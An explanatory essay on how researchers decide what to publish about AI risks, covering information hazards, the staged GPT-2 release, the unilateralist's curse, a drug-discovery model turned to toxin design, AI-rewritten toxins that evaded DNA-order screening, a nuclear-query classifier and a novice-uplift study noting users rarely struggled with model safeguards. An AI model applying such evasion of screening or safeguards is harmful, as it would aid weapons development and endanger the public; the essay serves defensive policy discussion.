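# Selective disclosure of AI risk models: what to publish and what to withhold

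## Why publishing knowledge about AI risk can both help and harm

Selective disclosure means publishing part of what one knows about a danger and withholding the rest. Anyone who works out how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm faces this choice. Many of the laboratories, universities, government institutes and independent researchers that do this work publish by default. Publication lets other people check the reasoning and prepare for the danger. It can also show someone who wants to cause the harm how to do it, or point a rival developer towards a new capability. Biologists, nuclear physicists and computer security researchers have argued over the same problem for decades, and people in AI have adopted much of their vocabulary.

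A *risk model* describes how AI could lead to harm. It covers the actors, the steps they take, the conditions that have to hold, and how likely all of this is. A *threat model* is the part of a risk model that describes one specific route to harm. A risk model of AI-assisted fraud would cover who the fraudsters are, what tools they can get, and how often they succeed. One threat model within it would describe a criminal who imitates a chief executive's voice over the phone. Defenders need this detail because it is hard to prepare for a vague danger, but the same detail can help attackers.

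### True information that does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual name for the problem. An *information hazard*, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left false information aside and sorted the rest into a long typology, most of which has little to do with AI risk models. The kinds that matter here are these:

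- A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a capable developer needs, and a demonstration that the thing is possible helps too.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search among them. If defenders talk mostly about viruses, they tell him where to look.

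A risk model can create an attention hazard because it singles out the dangers that its author thinks most serious. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more an adversary gains from reading their analysis. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore a weaker reason to publish it than it seems. Clumsy secrecy also draws attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

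Bostrom's definition is also very broad. It covers a criminal whose location the police might learn, so a company could correctly call an embarrassing test result an information hazard. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposed keeping "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel she is halfway through. It chose the word *exfohazard* for information that doesn't harm the person who hears it but damages the world if it spreads, such as the DNA sequence of smallpox. Readers objected that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense, and that usage survives. Most of the dangerous knowledge in AI risk models is exfohazardous, because reading a threat model doesn't harm the reader.

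### Options between publication and secrecy

Researchers can usually publish part of their work and withhold the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that one AI project yields several things that researchers can release separately: the basic insight, the detailed results, the code, the datasets, the trained model and any easy-to-use tools.

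The mildest restriction is to publish the finding without the details. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models can bring people with limited bioscience training to expert level or beyond. The team acknowledged that this result was a potential attention hazard. It left out every operational detail but published aggregate results, reasoning that hiding them would leave governments and laboratories unaware of a fast-changing risk.

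Under *managed access*, only vetted people see the restricted material, and only on agreed terms. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests a version of this for AI systems that do research on sensitive subjects. Trusted institutions would use these systems through a monitored online service, with identity checks and detailed audits.

Researchers can also delay disclosure by releasing a system in stages, or by telling the people who can fix a flaw first and the public after a set time, which security researchers call *coordinated disclosure*. Delay only works while the withheld material stays secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the model itself later. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the hosted release.

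Finally, researchers can withhold the material. This takes no effort, which may explain why they so often do nothing more. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, half of which withheld their source code or prompts. Those papers were no more likely than the rest to take steps to help defenders. Only four of the 27 disclosed vulnerabilities, gated access or gave defenders advice specific to language models, the same number as among the 27 that released the material.

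### GPT-2 and Grover

AI researchers had their first big public argument about these options in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word of a text and can write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated phishing. The company released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the trained full-size model, the dataset and the training code. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

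OpenAI knew that others could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. Its release experiment combined delay with managed access. In May it published a medium version and shared the two largest with selected partners. It published a larger version in August and the full model in November.

Replicating GPT-2 turned out to be cheap. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post, estimated that training such a model in a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. That August, OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

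One of the better-known models to follow was Grover, which a team at the University of Washington designed to write fake news so that they could study the attack and defend against it. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found that the best existing detectors could tell machine-written from human-written news with 73% accuracy, while Grover reached 92% when adapted as a detector. They took this as a reason to release strong generators.

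Rowan Zellers made the wider case for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He argued that Grover was not yet good or controllable enough to do much damage, and that a serious adversary would train something larger anyway, since the biggest Grover model cost only $35,000. He also argued that defenders needed the actual model to work with. OpenAI had argued the opposite, but the two groups' practices differed less than their arguments. The Washington team published its code and smaller models at once and at first gave the largest, Grover-Mega, only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. OpenAI counted this as a staged release similar to its own. Zellers conceded that his team made up its vetting rules "in a completely unilateral way".

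When OpenAI released the full model after the delay, *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, though the company had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It is therefore unclear whether the delay prevented misuse or the model was never much use to criminals. OpenAI became more restrictive afterwards. According to its comment to the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, it offered the far more capable GPT-3 in 2020 through an online interface that let developers build on the model.

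### Who gains more from publication, attackers or defenders?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, noticed that nearly everyone in the GPT-2 dispute argued by analogy with computer security. OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from that field, and its critics replied with another argument from it, that attackers will find the weakness anyway and defenders need to see it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the analogy holds and built a framework for judging whether a disclosure will do more to promote misuse or to prevent it.

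They begin with *counterfactual discovery* (they call it "counterfactual possession"), the chance that others would have found the same thing without publication. Publication adds little harm if attackers would have worked it out themselves or learned it from other attackers. People in the GPT-2 debate made this point constantly, but they less often noted that publication also adds little benefit if defenders already know. Warning defenders about an obvious misuse is therefore redundant, while pointing out one of many hidden weaknesses can help them a great deal.

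The second factor is the ability to use the knowledge. An attacker has to come across the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to have found it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight is most useful to strong groups that nearly found it themselves, while code helps weaker groups and a trained model helps those who cannot pay for training. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. In November 2019, OpenAI published a detector for GPT-2's text that was about 95% accurate, and acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

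The effect of publishing also depends on whether a defence is available. A superficial change may remove some weaknesses, but others lie in the foundations of the system, and some attacks overwhelm any protection. Shevlane and Dafoe give uranium enrichment in the 1960s as the extreme case. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped its neighbour build a better bunker.

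Even where a defence exists, someone has to pay to deploy it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace master-keyed systems in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the disclosure habits of his own field, computer security, where fixes can be sent over the internet.

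Software flaws do well on all of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Disclosure therefore often favours the defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare. (AI systems now find software flaws too, and the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes later.)

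Much AI misuse exploits people rather than software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which no one can patch or would want to. Detection only partly solves the problem. Screening for fake voices might require surveillance of ordinary calls and cause many false alarms. When the Grover team filtered out the articles that its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on them. The defenders are also often large technology companies whose strong research staffs have probably found the relevant insight already.

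Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from this that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with examples but no measurements. Some AI findings are also much more like software flaws than like faked voices. For example, a company that learns of a hole in the safeguards of a model on its own servers can close it for every user at once, if it knows how. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that those benefits could justify publishing something that would be a bad idea on security grounds alone.

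They also warn against judging a single paper by its present weaknesses. Critics of OpenAI's caution objected that GPT-2's text was hard to steer and so would not help propagandists much. Later models, such as Grover, began to fix that problem.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the factors combine. It is a simplification, and all its numbers are invented. Let B be the harm that defenders would avert if they knew the finding, and H the harm that attackers would do if they knew it. Let r be the chance that the defenders would learn it anyway, and q the chance that the attackers would. Publication only makes a difference where a side would otherwise have stayed ignorant, so

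Net benefit = (1 − r)B − (1 − q)H

The remaining factors are part of B and H. B is close to zero if no defence exists or nobody can afford to spread it, and H is close to zero if attackers cannot use the knowledge.

| Case | r | q | B | H | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have an even chance of learning it anyway | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Attackers would very probably learn it anyway | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 8 − 4 = +4 |
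| Both sides would probably learn it anyway | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Even chance again, with the details left out | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 6.4 − 5 = +1.4 |

Only q differs between the first two rows, and it changes the answer from "withhold" to "publish". The break-even point is q = 0.8, so two sensible people who agree about everything else can disagree about publication because one puts q at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Neither has a good way to measure it. In the last row, leaving out the details hinders defenders a little and attackers a lot, so a partial release is better than silence. That holds only if the details are more useful to attackers than to defenders.

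*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the answers of AI search tools, uses nearly the same reasoning. Firms already sell this manipulation as a service, so would-be manipulators can buy the know-how (a high q). Defenders lack figures on how serious the problem is (a low r). The team published its measurements but withheld the templates that generate the manipulative content.

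Researchers disagree about what q should include. In May 2019 OpenAI counted "the likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others" among its reasons for releasing a larger GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude publication by others. If every researcher publishes because the next one will, they all release something they might together have preferred to withhold. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to follow. Suppose q is 0.9 only because another laboratory is about to publish, and would otherwise be 0.5. Under this rule, the first row applies and the finding should stay private. This seems right for a small field whose members talk to one another. It is harder to accept for a lone researcher who knows that a rival will publish the same finding next week whatever she does, because withholding hers would protect nobody.

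### When many people can each publish alone

Suppose ten groups have made the same dangerous discovery and publishing it would be a mistake. Each group decides carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty groups, the chance that at least one publishes rises to about 88%.

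Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). For N agents who each have a chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The effect arises even though nobody in the model is selfish or careless, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The more agents there are, the further the most optimistic one's judgement is likely to be from the truth.

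Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and a colleague, also replicated a version of the model and published it, in part to show that holding back was futile. Leahy's restraint could not prevent publication, because it took only one group to decide otherwise. The lack of visible misuse suggests that publication did little harm, so it may not have been a mistake in this case.

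Bostrom and his co-authors discuss several remedies. The groups can pool their evidence before anyone acts, although pooling dangerous knowledge may itself leak it. They can hold a vote and abide by it, or defer to an institution that has authority over the question. A group that cannot contact the others can still require a higher estimate of an action's value before acting. In one version of the model, where estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should wait for an estimate above 1.

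*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that rational agents can escape much of the unilateralist's curse by allowing for it, so the curse is not a flaw in all collective action. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it is less reassuring in practice, because a group can adjust only if it knows that others hold the same finding, and roughly how many.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, based on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Dissidents and whistleblowers often did good by acting against the judgement of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that the curse may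 have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Neither side has a proper count of cases. The 65% figure also depends on the groups making independent errors. Ten groups that read the same papers and share the same assumptions will tend to be wrong together, which brings the chance of a wrongful release back down towards 10% but raises the chance that all ten will withhold something the public needed to know.

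### What openness is good for

A risk model may include a step that doesn't work or a badly estimated probability, and defenders who rely on it will then prepare for the wrong thing. Outsiders can correct these errors only if they can read the model. Because OpenAI had published its concerns about GPT-2, critics could reply that the text was too hard to steer, and others could use newer models to answer them. But OpenAI released only part of its work, and CSET reports the complaint that this made the work harder to replicate and verify.

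Secrecy also leads people to duplicate work. More than five groups rebuilt GPT-2, and OpenAI found it hard to talk to them because the conversations touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. Groups that keep their results private also can't learn from one another's failures.

Outsiders can do work that the original team lacks the time or skill to do. In a study by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing at 6.07 out of 10 for the medium version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because the last two scores were so close. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Both groups had managed access, so a good deal of scrutiny is possible without full publication. But OpenAI chose its own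 partners, and a laboratory that does this may leave out the critics it most needs to hear from.

Decisions to withhold need checking too. When OpenAI said that GPT-2 was too risky to release in full, many machine learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt, but they could do little to check without the model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a disclosure ladder that lets researchers withhold some material, but warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective opacity. It would require a safety reviewer from outside the study to take part in each decision to restrict material.

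## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: publishing the finding and restricting the details

The case for withholding information is strongest for weapons that can kill thousands of people, because one misuse could do enormous harm and vaccines and antidotes take years to develop and distribute. Even so, people who study how AI might help someone build such weapons have often published their conclusions and restricted only the details. They differ over who keeps the details and who may check them. A small drug company kept them to itself, Microsoft gave them to a non-profit organisation that vets people who apply for access, and a US government agency kept them under the secrecy laws that already cover nuclear weapons.

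### A drug-discovery program that designed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposes molecules, predicts their effects, and normally avoids any that are likely to be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to a conference on the misuse of new technology. The company's scientists had never given the subject much thought, so as an experiment they set the software to look for toxic molecules instead.

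Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the program produced about 40,000 molecules that met the target the scientists had set in less than six hours. These included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents known, and several other chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. Many of the molecules were new, and the program predicted that some would be more toxic than the publicly known agents.

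The team published the idea of the experiment, the running time and the number of molecules. It withheld the molecules themselves and the details needed to repeat the work, and it made none of the substances. The team presented the paper as a wake-up call to a field that gives its scientists almost no training on misuse. It suggested better ethics teaching, a hotline for reporting concerns, and controlled online access to sensitive programs, like the access OpenAI had given to GPT-3. Fabio Urbina also told The Verge, as a reason for publishing, that if his company could do this, somebody hostile was probably thinking of it already or soon would be.

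That argument applies better to the idea than to the molecules. Anyone who runs this kind of software could think of reversing its goal, so keeping the idea secret would have offered very little protection. A finished list of candidate molecules would have saved a poisoner some work, and the company gave up little by withholding it because drug designers could take the warning seriously without it.

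It is less clear how much the list would have helped a poisoner. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline, pointed out that anyone who wanted a nerve agent could use an existing one, since those are already dangerous enough. Making and handling such a substance is also much harder than designing it. The toxicity figures were predictions, and outsiders could not test them without the molecules. Two of the four authors worked on arms control or weapons defence, so the company had expert advice, but the people who ran the experiment also decided what to disclose about it.

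### Rewritten toxins and the screening of DNA orders

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project began with a similar question about proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order determines its shape and largely determines what it does. A scientist who wants to make a newly designed protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. These companies check who the customer is and screen each order for resemblance to known toxins and pathogens, but AI design tools can produce proteins that don't resemble any of them.

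In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin's sequence while preserving its shape. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of ricin, a plant toxin, entirely on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then ran the sequences through their screening systems. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the systems did not detect the rewritten sequences.

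Horvitz and Wittmann showed this result to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity official in the White House science office called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The two men then assembled a larger group, including makers of screening software, and widened the test from ricin to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The group generated a few hundred to a couple of thousand variants of each, roughly 70,000 in all.

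Before the fix, results varied widely between software tools. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that some tools flagged barely any of the variants that looked most dangerous. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes tests in which software from four developers failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the fix, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original.

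The phrase "most likely to work" rests on computer predictions of each variant's shape, and nobody made the toxins to test them. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, an outside expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, thought the risk serious but noted that the study had not considered whether anyone could produce the proteins. Many of them might be impractical to make in useful quantities. So although the 97% is a good measure of how the software improved, it is a poor guide to how much danger there was in the first place.

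James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and took part in the project, has acknowledged that disclosure decisions are harder because a team can't build a suspected weapon to test whether it is one. Researchers at the US standards agency NIST have since worked with members of the Microsoft group on a way around this problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues use harmless proteins as stand-ins so they can do laboratory experiments without making anything toxic.

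### A quick repair and a slow publication

The screening companies patched the original ricin problem within a week or two, by Wittmann's account, and his team had a first paper within a month. The wider programme of testing and repair took ten months and, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, the group kept all of it confidential until the patches were in wide use. Around July 2024 the group told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The preprint followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the final paper, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in October 2025.

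This is coordinated disclosure, and it worked about as well as it does for software. The defenders were few, already knew one another through the consortium, and could install a fix. Most of the two years went to working out what the paper should contain and how to release it, which Wittmann said took his team a year and a half or more.

The team had asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts for advice. Some thought that nobody should ever share such information, given how many people an engineered pathogen could kill, while others thought that nobody could build defences without it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Diggans said that each reviewer's opinion followed their own tolerance for risk, and that the most cautious reviewers had the most influence because information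 tended to be cut from the paper until everyone was satisfied.

When any reviewer can insist on a cut, the most cautious one decides for the whole group, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless passage, it has only about a 35% chance of being kept. A panel that requires unanimity to keep a passage will therefore remove many harmless ones, even if every member is sensible.

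In this case, the peer reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the sensitive details that the authors had withheld, and the authors had to find a way to supply them without printing them. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said that the final paper contains a lot of information that the preprint had left out. So the first round of review probably cut too much, at least in the judgement of the people who made the cuts.

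Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that his company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. EvolutionaryScale had excluded millions of viral sequences from the training data of its ESM-3 model. This made the model worse at tasks such as predicting viral fitness, which matters to vaccine developers. A narrower question makes agreement easier, but it may also exclude the unfamiliar dangers that a review most needs to catch, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the reviewers were right.

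Diggans concluded that the field needs shared definitions and formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. Some have since appeared in draft. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, provides a decision framework and toolkit. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, proposes how to manage access to the AI design tools themselves.

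### Who may see the Paraphrase data

The authors' solution was managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. They first asked how much each item would add to what a person could already do with open-source tools, which is the test of counterfactual discovery again. Items that added little went into the public paper. They sorted the rest into three tiers of increasing sensitivity:

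- the rewritten protein sequences, which would save a wrongdoer the work of generating them
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged
- the complete code, which would supply the whole process ready-made

Researchers who want any of this apply to IBBIS and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian explained that she and her colleagues assumed most applicants should succeed and tried to define what should rule a person out. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a tie to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake.

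Under the scheme, IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

The IBBIS scheme is a large improvement on earlier arrangements. The Grover team vetted applicants for its fake-news model under rules it wrote alone, and Urbina's company set up no outside committee. Under the IBBIS scheme, a scientist who doubts the 97% figure can ask for the data and check it, and a company that wants to build better screening software can ask for the code.

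AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but it is less independent than that suggests, because Alexanian, its technical lead, co-wrote the paper and Microsoft funds the gatekeeping. Under the non-disclosure terms, a researcher who finds a mistake may have to report it without showing the evidence, and her readers would then have to trust her much as they now trust the authors. The requirement to belong to a recognisable institution will be easiest for people at rich universities to meet. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, raised this problem at the National Academies workshop and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules.

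Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison objected more broadly there. He wanted openness to remain the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. He said that if the likely harm of some work far outweighs its benefit, researchers should think about that long before publication and perhaps not do it. He has a point about timing, because by the time Horvitz and Wittmann were arguing over a manuscript, the dangerous files already existed and someone had to guard them. But their work also led to a repair, which nobody would have made without first finding the flaw.

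### A nuclear filter built on classified knowledge

Managed access of this kind would not work for nuclear weapons, because the people who know most about them are not allowed to discuss the details with outsiders, even reputable ones. To keep its chatbot from helping someone build a nuclear bomb, an AI company has to know which answers would help, and much of that knowledge is classified.

American law makes the difficulty worse. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor of 1954 restrict all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, read literally, the Act classifies it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a government document. In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine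 that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech. Nobody has settled how the doctrine applies to a chatbot that assembles restricted information from public sources, so a company that tested for this on its own could not be sure it was acting legally.

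*Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Government specialists first spent about a year testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure setting. They then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from innocent ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept its security classification low enough to share it with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two categories.

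This way, the NNSA could tell the company what to look for without explaining why it was dangerous. A customs service does something similar when it gives shipping clerks a list of parts to stop without telling them what a smuggler could build from those parts.

In a preliminary test on synthetic conversations, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous queries about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. When Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's real traffic, it did raise false alarms, for instance when events in the Middle East led people to ask about news involving nuclear weapons. A second program that looks at groups of flagged conversations together helped identify these conversations as harmless.

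Those later false alarms are no surprise, because a small test can't establish that a rate is zero. The published percentages imply that only about a quarter of the test conversations were innocent. If the test had, for example, 300 conversations, about 75 would have been innocent, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 4% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The test therefore couldn't rule out a 4% rate, which would mean 40,000 false alarms in a million innocent conversations about nuclear subjects.

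Outsiders can do little beyond this sort of arithmetic. They can't see the indicators, so they can't tell whether the list is complete or whether it would flag a physics student. They also can't see what the specialists found in their year of probing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Wired that if Claude had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any would be little evidence of how thorough the government's questions had been. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists also told Wired that he wanted Anthropic to say more about the risk model it had in mind.

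Stephenson's request would be the easier one to meet. Anthropic could publish whether it fears a terrorist group, a small state or a curious teenager without revealing a nuclear secret, and leave the indicators with the NNSA. A filter's usefulness depends partly on which of these it is meant to stop. A state with its own physicists probably gains little from a chatbot. A small group might gain more, but it would still have to obtain the nuclear material, which a filter on conversations does nothing to prevent.

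The NNSA provides a real check on Anthropic, and it knows more about the subject than any academic reviewer. But nobody outside the partnership checks their joint work. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That would help spread the defence, but the public would have no better idea of whether it works.

### Reporting that chatbots help novices

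*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares novices who could use large language models with novices who had only the ordinary internet. All the work took place on computers, which is what "in silico" means. Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, led the study. The team was worried about its main result, even though it had no dangerous molecule or sequence to hide.

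The team recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they answered written questions, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. They usually did one longer task each, either with the models or without them. The tasks came from eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were leading ones from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

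Novices with the models did better on seven of the eight sets. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The team described them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. That is still a big effect, but policymakers who see only the headline figure could overestimate it.

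Experts working without language models also had scores on four of the sets, and the assisted novices beat them on three. On a test of practical virology, assisted novices scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and unassisted novices 5.1%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. The models made no clear difference on only one set, for which everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance. The team suspects that this removed much of the advantage, because the models help people find the right literature.

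The study has other limits. Participants knew which group they were in, and a missing instruction affected one task. More importantly, participants did no laboratory work, which depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. The team acknowledged that it didn't know how its results would carry over to the lab.

The paper contains scores for each set of questions, the names of the models and a description of how participants used them, but no operational instructions. It was published despite the attention hazard, under a principle it calls "informed openness", so that governments and companies could prepare rules, training and access controls before such capabilities are widespread.

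The objection that even this much disclosure is too much has some historical support. In a 1999 memo, which a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily someone could make them. Those enemies had presumably meant to improve defences. Al-Qaeda then started a small weapons programme, though there is no public evidence that it ever produced a working biological weapon.

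The uplift study could have the same effect on someone who had assumed that such weapons were beyond him. Leaving out the protocols doesn't prevent this, because the encouragement comes from the headline findings. One of these is that 89.6% of the participants with access to the models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. A would-be attacker may find that more encouraging than any accuracy score, although it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure includes people who said nothing about safeguards.

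But attackers can find most of this out for themselves. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question, and before the study appeared, Anthropic had said publicly that it had tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 partly because of its own tests with novices. A government can't learn the size of the effect so easily, because measuring it takes a comparison group, scored tasks and dozens of people with hours to spare. In the terms of the earlier worked example, this favours publication, because attackers have a high chance of learning the gist without it and defenders have a low chance of learning the size of the effect.

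Readers also respond to data. Alexanian recalled that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design were pleased with the Paraphrase preprint because it was so concrete. Many earlier papers on AI and biosecurity had contained little data, and the scientists had found them less convincing. Alexanian thought the data was often missing because the authors feared information hazards. A warning that leaves out all its evidence to be safe may draw attention to the danger without persuading anyone.

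The team could have briefed governments and AI companies in private, as Horvitz and Wittmann did at first. This is the best alternative to publication, and it might have been better for the safeguards finding, at least for the few months a company would need to respond. It suits the main result less well. Horvitz and Wittmann needed to reach a few dozen companies that could install a patch, but there is no patch for a general-purpose model's ability to explain virology well. The remedies include stricter rules for AI developers and mandatory screening of DNA orders, which need legislation. Lawmakers would have to defend these measures in public against companies that stand to lose money, and that would be hard if they were not allowed to cite the figures.

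## Software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview: secrecy with an end date

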